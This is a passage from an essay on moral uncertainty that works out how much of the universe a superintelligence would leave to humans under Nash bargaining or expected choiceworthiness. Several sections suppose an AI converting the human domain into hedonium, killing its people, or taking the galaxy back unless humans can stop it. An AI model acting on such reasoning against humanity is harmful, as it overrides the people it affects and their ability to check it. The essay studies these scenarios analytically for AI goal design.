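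We can use their figures to work out when both sides would accept the compromise. Suppose each side gets no value from its worst policy, and that without a deal a lottery picks one of the extremes. The total utilitarian then prefers the compromise if humans have more than a 0.01% chance of getting everything, and people with the ordinary human perspective prefer it if that chance is below 90%. The Nash bargain also selects the compromise at any credence in the human perspective between about 0.01% and 90%, if value on that perspective rises at one constant rate up to the 0.01% share and at another after it.

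Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a similar division in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). In their example, most people have common-sense values and turn the Milky Way into a utopia, while a group of total utilitarians takes all the other galaxies. Each side gets almost everything it wants. The essay recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to views that are easy to satisfy, because other views would lose so little. A footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collected version of the essays, adds that the importance of doing so depends on how one puts limited and unlimited theories on a common scale. In a Nash bargain, its importance doesn't depend on that scale.

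Human-protective theories may be harder to satisfy than Theory H, which reaches its maximum at one galaxy only because the model stipulates it. Suppose instead that n galaxies are worth n/(n + 1) to H, so that one galaxy provides half of the possible value, nine provide 90% and 99 provide 99%. Humans then get about 105,000 galaxies, because H's representative always has some use for another one. That is still only a millionth of the universe.

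Forethought argues that most theories with an upper limit on value would still call for nearly everything. The universe beyond our reach probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, our descendants can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that flattens out is almost a straight line, so the theory behaves as if it had no limit.

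This is true of the curve n/(n + 1). If we count a trillion galaxies of flourishing people elsewhere, the bargain gives humans 9.9 billion galaxies instead of 105,000. It isn't true of a curve on which each additional galaxy closes half of the remaining gap to full value. Each galaxy does this no matter how many people live elsewhere, so humans still get about 33 galaxies.

A theory that gives weight only to humanity's own future avoids the problem, because distant civilisations don't count. Forethought objects that such a theory can favour one plan even when another offers better odds of reaching any given level of total value. This objection is serious for a theory about total value, but less so for one that is supposed to give humans special weight.

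### Theories that always want more

If more human flourishing is always better, the human theory gets a share equal to its credence, which is ten billion galaxies. Forethought thinks two theories of this kind would rarely gain much by trading, because each requires nearly all the resources for its own particular purpose. The exception is a hybrid good, the essay's term for a single use of resources that is valuable on both theories. For example, a society of people who are both blissful and wise might satisfy those who value only bliss and those who mainly value wisdom.

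Suppose future people could change themselves so much that a galaxy of them was worth 80% as much as a galaxy of hedonium on theory A, and 80% as much as a galaxy of ordinary people on the human theory. In the Nash bargain, these changed people would get half of all galaxies and hedonium the other half. The human theory would reach 40% of its maximum instead of 10%, and theory A would still reach 90%. Changed people improve the bargain only if their two percentages add up to more than 100. Ordinary thriving people fall far short of that on Häggström's figures, so people would have to change a great deal. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such changes could destroy personal identity or other things we value about human nature.

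Some theories that sound modest may also call for ever more resources. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." On such a theory, an AI has no duty to create anyone, and only the eight billion people alive today would have a claim. But a digital mind on faster hardware fits more experience into each year, so existing people could benefit from enormous resources if they became digital. If each of them could use a whole galaxy, the theory's claim would be 8% of the universe, and at a credence of 0.1 its representative would get the full 8%.

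The same theory would stop favouring humans once digital minds existed, because they would then be existing people too. Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar, who argued in 2010 that humans have a moral reason to oppose creating beings with stronger claims than ours.

The size of the demand also depends on when the bargain takes place. Forethought points out that if a Nash bargain happened now, many people might get most of what they want from goods whose value diminishes quickly. Once they were rich, they would already have those goods, and the value they got from more resources might grow in proportion to the amount. The effect can be large. On the slightly greedier version of theory H, the galaxies beyond the first provide only the last 1% of the value. Its representative got one galaxy when he started with nothing. If humans already hold the Milky Way, and the other galaxies stay unused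 unless the theories agree, he bargains only over that last 1% and gets ten billion galaxies.

### Theories about how people are treated

In a rights theory, it matters that nobody kills, robs or coerces people, but not how many people there are. Shulman and Bostrom note that many such theories treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and taking other people's as wrong. An AI that followed one of these theories could not take Earth from humans just because digital minds would benefit more from it.

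However, people could keep all these rights and still starve. Digital minds might multiply until wages fell to the cost of running one, which could be less than a human needs to live. A universal basic income might not help, because if digital minds had an equal claim to it, an equal payment would shrink until humans couldn't live on it. Payments that aimed at equal benefits would go to digital minds, because the money that buys a human one day of life could buy a digital mind a year. With equal votes, digital minds would be the majority and could change the property laws. A rights theory therefore protects humanity reliably only if people have a right to enough to live on, which makes its demand much like theory H's.

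Suppose the value on a rights theory is 1 if the AI respects the rights and 0 if it doesn't, and respecting them reduces the total value on theory A by a fraction c. Under the bargain, the AI respects the rights for certain if c is at most p, the credence in the rights theory. If c is larger, it respects them with probability p/c.

| What the rights theory demands | Cost on theory A | Chance that the AI respects it |
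|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the Milky Way and nobody harms them | 1 in 100 billion | 100% |
| Protections for all minds that lower the value of the universe by 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Protections for all minds that halve it | 50% | 20% |
| A ban on hedonium | 100% | 10% |

Someone who believes in rights would probably not accept a 20% chance of respecting them, since many such theories hold that it is wrong to gamble with a person's rights at all. But respecting rights for humans alone requires giving up so little that no gamble is necessary.

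It is harder to say why humans alone should have this protection. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a principle that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. They ask whether favouring humans over such beings would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Our closer ties to members of our own communities may not justify it, because we might be closer to digital minds that work as our advisors and assistants than to human strangers on the other side of the globe. These arguments are a reason to lower one's credence in theory H, but the bargain would not take away any of the galaxy unless that credence fell below about one in 100 billion.

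Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a good compromise than to keep one side from later overriding the other's interests. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the compromise. They also compare protecting humans to protecting other minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They are less sure that it is acceptable to engineer new minds' preferences to secure their consent, since many people would object to doing this to human children. Unlike a child, though, a digital mind may have no natural default, so its programmers would have to choose some preferences for it.

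### Theories on which the preserve is bad

So far, the only drawback of the preserve has been that it uses a galaxy that could have held hedonium. But people in the preserve would sometimes suffer. Suppose we reduce A's credence by 0.05, to 0.85, and give that 0.05 to a theory on which only suffering matters. Suppose also that human suffering is the only kind at stake. A's representative hardly cares what happens to one galaxy, so the outcome depends on the other two representatives. H has twice as much credence as the suffering theory, so humans get two-thirds of the galaxy.

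The two representatives could do better by changing how people live. If the preserve could eliminate 90% of the suffering while losing 10% of its value on theory H, both would prefer this to splitting the galaxy, and humans would get all of it. Shulman and Bostrom likewise suggest that any consensus should include preventing extremely bad lives, even if humans lose something by it, because people can thrive without such lives. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests scenarios in which people who want to reduce suffering gain by trading with people who have other goals.

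This kind of deal would not work if any suffering spoils the future. Forethought describes theories that add up good and bad things separately and limit how much the good can be worth. On one version, a single star system's worth of bad things in a universe full of good ones destroys more than half of the achievable value. If even a small amount of suffering is as bad as a galaxy full of it, removing 90% of the suffering achieves nothing, and the bargain becomes a lottery in which humans have a two-in-three chance of getting the whole galaxy and a one-in-three chance of getting nothing.

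A theory with an even darker view of life is less of a threat to the human galaxy. Häggström imagines an AI that discovers that every sentient being experiences more suffering than pleasure, so the best possible world has no sentient beings in it. He suggests that evolution might have deluded people about their own happiness. On this theory, hedonium is as unwelcome as humans, and there would be a hundred billion galaxies of it. Like the wilderness theory's representative, this theory's representative would therefore use his bargaining power to keep part of the universe empty, and the human galaxy would survive. Forethought mentions environmentalist views on which settling other star systems could be a moral catastrophe. Their representatives would have similar priorities, because A's plans would affect far more of the universe than H's.

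### When anything short of the best is wrong

On theory A, losing one galaxy is a hundred-billionth as bad as losing them all. But under hedonistic consequentialism as Bostrom defined it, only the best feasible action is right, so the preserve and a universe run entirely for humans are both wrong. If the theory has no degrees of wrongness, filling every galaxy with hedonium is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0.

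The representatives then have nothing to compromise over. With two opposed options, the Nash solution is again a lottery weighted by credence, and humans have a one-in-ten chance of keeping the galaxy. The result is the same whether gains are measured from the worst option, the worst option on the Pareto frontier or the random dictator outcome. H's representative can't trade control of the other galaxies for the Milky Way, because to A's representative 99,999,999,999 galaxies are worth no more than none. In the marketplace, H's representative owns ten billion galaxies and keeps the one he needs, so A's representative never gets anything he values.

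Many consequentialists would probably accept degrees of wrongness, since a theory without them would treat a donor who gives everything except one pound like a donor who gives nothing. Even Häggström, who complains that the preserve would be far worse than any other immoral act, implies that some wrongs are greater than others. By that reasoning, giving up every galaxy is a hundred billion times worse than giving up one, and A's representative can still concede the Milky Way.

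Some theories may lie in between. Suppose that, on theory A, doing anything wrong at all loses a fraction w of the total value, and the rest of the loss depends on how much hedonium is missing. Humans then keep the galaxy with probability p/w, or for certain if w is at most p.

| Value lost on theory A by doing anything wrong (w) | Humanity's chance of the galaxy |
|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% |
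| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 10% |

A small credence in the strict theory is enough to remove the guarantee. Suppose the credences are 0.1 in H, 0.89 in the ordinary version of A and 0.01 in the strict version. The ordinary version's representative has almost no stake in whether humans keep one galaxy, so the lottery is between H's representative and the strict one. Humans keep the galaxy with a probability of 0.1/0.11, or about 91%. If the strict version also had a credence of 0.1, the probability would be 50%.

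This is a serious weakness, because few people who are uncertain about morality could rule out the strict theory completely. Defenders of the formula could reply that a theory without degrees of wrongness doesn't rank gambles between wrong acts, so it lacks the 0s and 1s that the formula requires. But if they exclude it for that reason, they may also have to exclude strict rights theories, some of which would protect humans.

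### How many theories could claim a domain

Theory H is probably many theories. Forethought argues that ethics has many free parameters, meaning questions people could answer differently even after long reflection. Two people might both accept classical utilitarianism and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. People who want to protect humanity could similarly disagree about how many humans there should be, whether they may redesign their bodies, and whether wild animals should live alongside them.

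If each version of H needed one galaxy of its own and any galaxy would do, a total credence of 0.1 split equally would be enough for up to ten billion versions to have one each. Ten billion versions would together hold a tenth of the universe, the most their combined credence can win from a representative who always wants more. Splitting H into versions can therefore make the human domain much larger, but only up to that limit.

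However, the versions of H might all want the Milky Way. Forethought notes that some groups may value our own solar system more than distant galaxies. If ten versions of H each had a credence of 0.01 and each needed the whole Milky Way for its own way of life, each would get a tenth of it or a one-in-ten chance of all of it. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods, and Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob. Similarly, H's versions might find it easier to make deals with A's representative than with each other.

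The bargain also doesn't restrict what a domain can be used for. Suppose someone has a credence of one in a billion in a theory on which one galaxy should be full of beings who suffer. If that suffering is as bad on theory A as the same amount of hedonium is good, A's representative would lose the equivalent of two galaxies by conceding the domain. He would still concede it, because the theory needs a credence of only about 18 in a trillion to get it. H's representative would not object either, since distant galaxies don't matter on H.

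If a theory on which any such suffering spoils the whole future had a credence of 0.05, the chance of the suffering galaxy would fall to about two in 100 million. Without a theory like that, the bargain would protect the suffering galaxy for the same reason that it protects the human one.

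## Does an imagined bargain justify a real guarantee?

The bargain would protect a galaxy of suffering as readily as a human one, so its verdicts aren't justified just because a respectable formula produces them. One check is whether the main alternative, maximising expected choiceworthiness, gives the same answer. As before, the results for the galaxy are original work.

### The galaxy under expected choiceworthiness

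Expected choiceworthiness needs a common scale, and humanity's share depended on k, the ratio between the stakes on the two theories. Some philosophers set the scale using only the structure of each theory's own judgements. The simplest way, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt trace to a 2000 book by Ted Lockhart, is to rescale each theory's values so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same for every theory.

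If every possible division of the universe counts as an option, the values on both theories already run from 0 to 1, so they need no rescaling (k is 1) and humans keep the Milky Way. They would lose it only if the credence in theory H fell below about one in 100 billion. The Nash bargain, with gains measured from zero, stops giving them the whole galaxy at the same threshold.

The answer flips if we count only the options on the Pareto frontier. These are the divisions that give humans anything from nothing to one galaxy. On theory A, the worst of them is the preserve, which is only a hundred-billionth worse than the best. To make A's range as wide as H's, we have to multiply A's values by 100 billion, and losing one galaxy then matters as much on theory A as it does on theory H. Apart from a constant, the expected value of a human share h is

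(1 − p)(1 − h/s) + p(h/s)

This rises with h only if p is more than one half, so with p at 0.1, humans get nothing. The Nash bargain over the same frontier gives them a tenth of the galaxy.

This is awkward for anyone who hopes to protect humans, because without the frontier, a hopeless proposal to inject rats with random chemicals would have changed which grant Abdullah should make. The frontier version is also as sensitive to small changes in value here as it was in the bargain. If the galaxies beyond the first have even a little value on theory H, the human-run universe joins the frontier, the two ranges become equal again, and humans get the whole Milky Way instead of nothing.

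### Equal variance

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance of theories' values, as in the variance voting that Ecoffet and Lehman tested, to give theories with equal credence equal influence. Variance is the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean. As Baker (2024) explains in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, the procedure rescales each theory's values to a variance of 1 without changing their mean, then maximises expected choiceworthiness. It works only for a finite list of options, and it does not rescale a theory on which all the options are equally good.

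Suppose the list contains every division into whole galaxies, from none for humans to all 100 billion. On theory A, the values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.29. On theory H, one option is worth 0 and all the others are worth 1, so the standard deviation is about 0.000003. Rescaling divides each theory's values by their standard deviation. Taking the Milky Way from humans is then a loss of about 316,000 on theory H, while leaving it to them is a loss of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ on theory A. Humans would keep the galaxy even if the credence in H were one in a thousand trillion.

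That figure means little, because it depends on how the list is written. If we add 100 billion slightly different plans for hedonium everywhere, theory H has many disastrous options instead of one, and humans need a credence p of about 1.5 in 100 billion. If the list contains only evenly spaced divisions on the frontier, the two theories have the same spread but rank the options in opposite order, and humans get nothing unless p is above one half.

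Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention "broad" versions, which measure the spread over all possible options instead of the available ones. A broad version would protect the galaxy even if nobody could bring about a human-run universe. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the choice should not depend on whether that wider set includes dominated options either.

Baker mainly objects to equal say itself. He imagines someone who is evenly split between Peter Singer's demanding view of charity and Dudeism, a self-styled religion that teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, she should spend much more on charity than on bowling, since much more is at stake if Singer is right. But equal say gives Dudeism as much influence as Singer's view. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar worry about people's preferences, that equal say may give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind. The Nash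 bargain has this fault too, so Baker's objection is no reason to prefer it.

Bargaining compares better with a scale that applies to all theories whatever the options, which MacAskill and colleagues also defend. On such a scale, any theory has amplified versions, which give the same verdicts but hold that everything matters, for example, a thousand times more. No moral example can distinguish a theory from its amplification, and Baker argues that we can't know that every extreme amplification is false. If k is 1 on the original scale and someone has a credence of one in a billion in a version of A with stakes 10²⁰ times as high, the loss of one galaxy counts for 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰ × 10⁻¹¹ = 1. That is ten times what H contributes, so humans lose the Milky Way. An equally unlikely amplification of H would return it to them. In the Nash bargain, the only effect of an amplified theory is to add its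 credence to the original's.

### A verdict that moved

In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compared the bargain with a version of expected choiceworthiness that takes its scale from the structure of each theory. They judged the two equally good at ignoring dominated options. The bargain is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, but they were unsure whether fanaticism is a fault, and so how to count this difference. They had two objections to the bargain. It is indifferent between splitting resources and gambling for them, and its results depend on how much one decides at once. They therefore leaned towards expected choiceworthiness, but added that the best case for resisting this conclusion concerned fanaticism.

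*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, as published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, calls it an open question which approach is superior. The working paper's abstract on the Global Priorities Institute's website still gives the older verdict, next to a note that the journal has published the paper.

Neither of the two considerations from 2019 matters much for the galaxy. When gains start from zero, humans get it for certain, so they face no lottery, and a superintelligence could settle the Milky Way together with everything else. The choice between the two methods matters less here than which options fix the scale or the threat point, because both methods spare the galaxy if all divisions count and neither does if only the frontier counts.

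Plant reached the opposite conclusion from the 2019 draft and tentatively preferred bargaining, partly because of the problem of fanaticism. He compares two choices. In one, you can save a life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. In the other, you can save a life or convert someone to a religion that you think has a one-in-a-million chance of being true and that, if true, makes a conversion as good as saving a billion lives. The expected values are the same, but Plant thinks only the second long shot is a mistake, because saving a billion lives would certainly be valuable if you succeeded, whereas the conversion would almost certainly have no value.

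### Beckstead's trilemma

Avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks even when nobody is uncertain about morality. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

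Every way of valuing uncertain prospects must go wrong somewhere in this story:

- Recklessness: for any sure prize and any tiny probability, some larger prize is so good that the tiny chance of it is better than the sure prize.
- Timidity: some slight reductions in the probability of a prize are too bad for any increase in its size to make up for, however strictly one defines "slight".
- Intransitivity: some prospect is better than a second, which is better than a third, but the first is not better than the third.

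If a theory is not timid, the devil can always offer a prize big enough to make the next trade attractive, and by repeating such trades he can bring the probability of winning as close to zero as he likes. If the theory is also transitive, it must rank the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless.

Theory H is timid because it implies that one galaxy for certain is better than a 99.9% chance of a million galaxies. Theory A is reckless if there is no limit to the resources that might exist. Beckstead and Thomas argue that on approaches based on expected utility, anyone with any credence in a reckless theory must be reckless too.

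We can test this on the Milky Way. Suppose an AI can stake galaxies on a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning 10²⁰ galaxies for each one staked, and otherwise it loses them. On theory A, staking a galaxy is worth 100 billion times as much as keeping it, so A's representative wants to stake everything, including the Milky Way. The table shows the outcome for humans with p at 0.1, ignoring the tiny chance that the AI wins.

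| Method | AI can leave the Milky Way out | AI must stake everything or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, k fixed at 1 before the offer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal ranges over all options | One galaxy | Nothing |
| Nash bargain, gains from zero | One galaxy | 10% chance of one galaxy |

With a fixed scale, leaving out the Milky Way is as bad on theory A as losing the entire universe was before the offer, and this outweighs the 0.1 from H. Equal ranges and the Nash bargain prevent that because they measure the loss as a fraction of what A could now gain. So humans are safe from A's recklessness only if A's representative can gamble without them.

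A parliament that compares options in pairs has intransitive preferences instead. If credences replace the probabilities in the devil's offers, the nth option is worth 10ⁿ on theories with a total credence of 0.999ⁿ and nothing on the rest. With enough delegates, each option beats the one before it by 999 votes to one among delegates whose theories value the two differently. Yet the first option beats the last almost unanimously. It is less clear how the trilemma applies to the Nash bargain, because the trilemma concerns rankings and, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, the Nash bargain picks something from a list without ranking the whole list.

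*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post about the paradox, argues that formal decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people can put it aside without being irrational, as they have for most of history. That seems fair for a person on her deathbed. It is less help to someone writing down the goal of a superintelligence, who would have to decide in advance how the AI should recognise that the tool has broken and what it should do then.

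### Whose credences, and when

Even a sound method depends on which credences it uses. MacAskill and colleagues don't settle whether to use a person's actual credences or those her evidence supports, although Baker notes that they later write about the credences one "should have". For a superintelligence, the candidates include the designers' credences, those of humanity as a whole, and the AI's own.

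How much this matters depends on the method. The table gives the human share in galaxies.

| Credence in H | Expected choiceworthiness, all divisions | Expected choiceworthiness, frontier | Nash, gains from zero | Nash, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One in a million | 1 | 0 | 1 | One millionth |
| One in a trillion | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | One trillionth |

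The exact credence rarely matters when gains start from zero, but when the frontier is the threat point, the human share shrinks in proportion to the credence. If the galaxy has 100 billion stars, a credence of one in a million leaves people about 100,000 of them.

Using humanity's average credence would make the guarantee very hard to lose. If one person in eight billion had a credence of 0.08 in theory H and everyone else had none, the average would be one in 100 billion, which is enough to secure the whole galaxy when gains start from zero. But terrible theories would benefit too. One person with a credence of about 0.15 in the theory that calls for a galaxy of suffering could secure that galaxy, if nobody gave any credence to a theory that strongly opposed it. Averaging also treats a group's pooled opinions as one person's credences, whereas theories of moral uncertainty, as Barrett and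 Schmidt describe them, are about what individuals should do.

The AI's own credences are the most likely to be well informed and the easiest for its makers to manipulate, for example by training it to dismiss theory H. The credences that the evidence supports would not depend on anyone's training, but nobody can look them up, and the AI's credences might be the best available estimate of them.

An AI that keeps thinking about morality might also change its mind a great deal. Suppose its odds on H start at one to nine, and it then meets a series of independent arguments, each ten times as likely to look convincing if A is true as if H is true. After it has been convinced by ten of them, its credence in H is about 1.1 in 100 billion. If gains start from zero, humans still get the galaxy at that point, but only a tenth of it after the eleventh argument. With the frontier as the threat point,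 each of the eleven arguments cuts the human share by roughly a factor of ten.

### Striking the bargain once

Whether humans keep what they get therefore depends on whether the AI bargains once or bargains again whenever its credences change. Plant's discussion of moral information shows why this is hard to model. An ice-cream seller will pay for a weather forecast because rain would change his plans. Each representative in a moral bargain is already certain of his own theory, so it is unclear who would give anything up to learn more about morality. Plant suggests adding undecided representatives, who would benefit from making up their minds. But an undecided representative would need a way to act while in doubt, which the bargain was supposed to provide.

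Lloyd's answer was that representatives would happily consult an infallible oracle, since each expects to be proved right. A real AI can make mistakes, and this changes the result for the galaxy. Suppose the AI studies moral philosophy until it reaches a firm conclusion, and then bargains again. Let e be the chance that it wrongly settles on A if H is true.

A's representative expects to gain one galaxy, or 10⁻¹¹ of everything, from the second bargain. H's representative expects to lose the Milky Way with probability e. With gains measured from zero, reopening the bargain raises the Nash score only if (1 − p) × 10⁻¹¹ is greater than p × e. If p is 0.1, e must be below nine in 100 billion. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives the same limit if both theories have equal ranges over all divisions. Hardly anyone would trust a new kind of mind to be that reliable about ethics, so the representatives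 should agree to make the preserve permanent.

This is a better argument for a lasting guarantee than any claim that the AI must keep its word. It rests on comparing a certain but tiny loss if A is true with a small chance of an enormous loss if H is true. But it doesn't convince everyone. If each thriving being counts equally under both theories, then on Häggström's figures the galaxy is worth so much under theory A that the AI should always reopen the question.

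Reopening the bargain can also cause irreversible harm if the human share follows the AI's credence in H. This can happen even though a consistent reasoner doesn't expect her credence to rise or fall on average. Suppose the AI's credence falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and later returns to 0.1. When it falls, the AI converts nine-tenths of the human domain into hedonium, killing the people who live there. The AI could later rebuild the star systems and settle new people in them, which might satisfy the representative of H, but not anyone who cared about the people who died.

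### Should doubts about morality guide action at all?

Both methods assume that moral uncertainty should affect what people do. The philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson deny this. Baker attributes to them the view that people should do what the true moral theory requires, without hedging. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that someone can hold this view and still think that uncertainty about facts matters. She may consider the probability that a medicine will work when deciding whether to take it, but not the probability that an act is wrong when deciding whether to do it.

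If this is correct, neither the bargain nor the table above helps determine what the AI should do with the Milky Way. It should convert the galaxy if A is true and spare it if H is true, regardless of the 0.1.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply, in effect, that "should" has several senses. What someone objectively should do depends on all the facts, including moral ones. What she subjectively should do takes account of her uncertainty about ordinary facts. What she "super-subjectively" should do also takes account of her uncertainty about morality. Only this third sense gives her advice she can use when she doesn't know which moral theory is true.

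A well-known case shows that it can make sense to choose an option you know is not the best. A hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Blocking the right shaft saves them all, blocking the wrong one drowns them all, and blocking neither kills ten. You should clearly block neither, even though it is certain not to be the best option. The preserve has the same structure if the other galaxies have a little value on theory H. Hedonium everywhere is best on A, a human-run universe is best on H, and the preserve is very nearly best on both but best on neither. An AI that insisted on a chance of acting perfectly would have to choose hedonium everywhere or a human-run universe.

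The miners case concerns uncertainty about facts, so a sceptic can accept it and refuse to extend it to morality. Defenders of hedging, such as Tarsney in *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), then have to explain why factual and moral uncertainty are alike. Part of the answer is that a person who hesitates to eat chicken may not know which kind of uncertainty she has. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who also want moral doubt to guide action, make the likeness harder to defend by stressing the differences. Every outcome at a casino has a value in dollars, while rival moral theories may have no common unit. They use this point against expected choiceworthiness, but a sceptic could use it too.

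The sceptic also argues that hedging never ends. Someone who is unsure about morality may also be unsure whether to bargain or to maximise expected choiceworthiness, and Plant admits that he isn't sure bargaining can help with this. Baker describes one way to stop, which is to say that people should follow the correct decision theory whether or not they know what it is. But Harman and Weatherson say the same about morality itself, so a defender of hedging who stops at decision theory needs a reason for not stopping sooner. The most practical reason is that an uncertain AI can at least carry out an instruction to bargain or to average, but can't act on "do what is right". This shows that designers need some procedure for handling doubt, but not that the procedure has to be bargaining.

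On some accounts, people should follow the bargain because rationality requires them to pursue their moral aims consistently. An AI without moral aims would then violate no requirement by ignoring the bargain, so the bargain could protect humans only from an AI that already wanted to act well.

### Nobody signed the agreement

Even if the sceptics are wrong and an uncertain AI should follow the bargain, the result isn't an agreement with humanity. The bargaining is only a metaphor, and even in the metaphor, humans don't take part. H's representative speaks for a theory about humans, which could differ from what humans themselves want. In the model, only the amount of resources for humanity matters on theory H, so its representative wouldn't object if the AI replaced everyone alive today with new people who flourished just as much.

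If an AI later took the galaxy back, it would therefore not break a contract that people could invoke. At worst, it would make a moral mistake, and people would have no standing in the negotiation to point this out. The imagined agreement is a way of working out what an uncertain agent should do, and its authority comes from the reasons for using that method with the agent's credences in the moral theories.

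A real bargain between humans and an AI would work differently, because the weights would come from power instead of credence. Suppose the AI wants as many galaxies as possible, people need one, and both sides bargain equally well. If talks fail, the AI takes everything unless people stop it. The same Nash formula, now with equal weights, gives humans half of what the AI expects to lose in a conflict. They would get a whole galaxy if they had a one in 50 billion chance of stopping it altogether. Real people would need very little power, but they would have to keep it, or the AI could take the galaxy back. If they had no chance of stopping the AI, they would get nothing, however likely it was that theory H was true.

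Shulman and Bostrom discuss weights of this kind when they ask how to compare the preferences of different beings. Setting the weights by bargaining power, even hypothetical power, would stop super-beneficiaries from dominating through numbers or intensity, but they warn that it comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". It also gives no guidance to a stronger party that wants to help the vulnerable regardless of their power. A moral bargain can have the same flaw if its threat point is whatever would happen without a deal. When the threat point was an AI serving theory A, humans got nothing from the bargain either.
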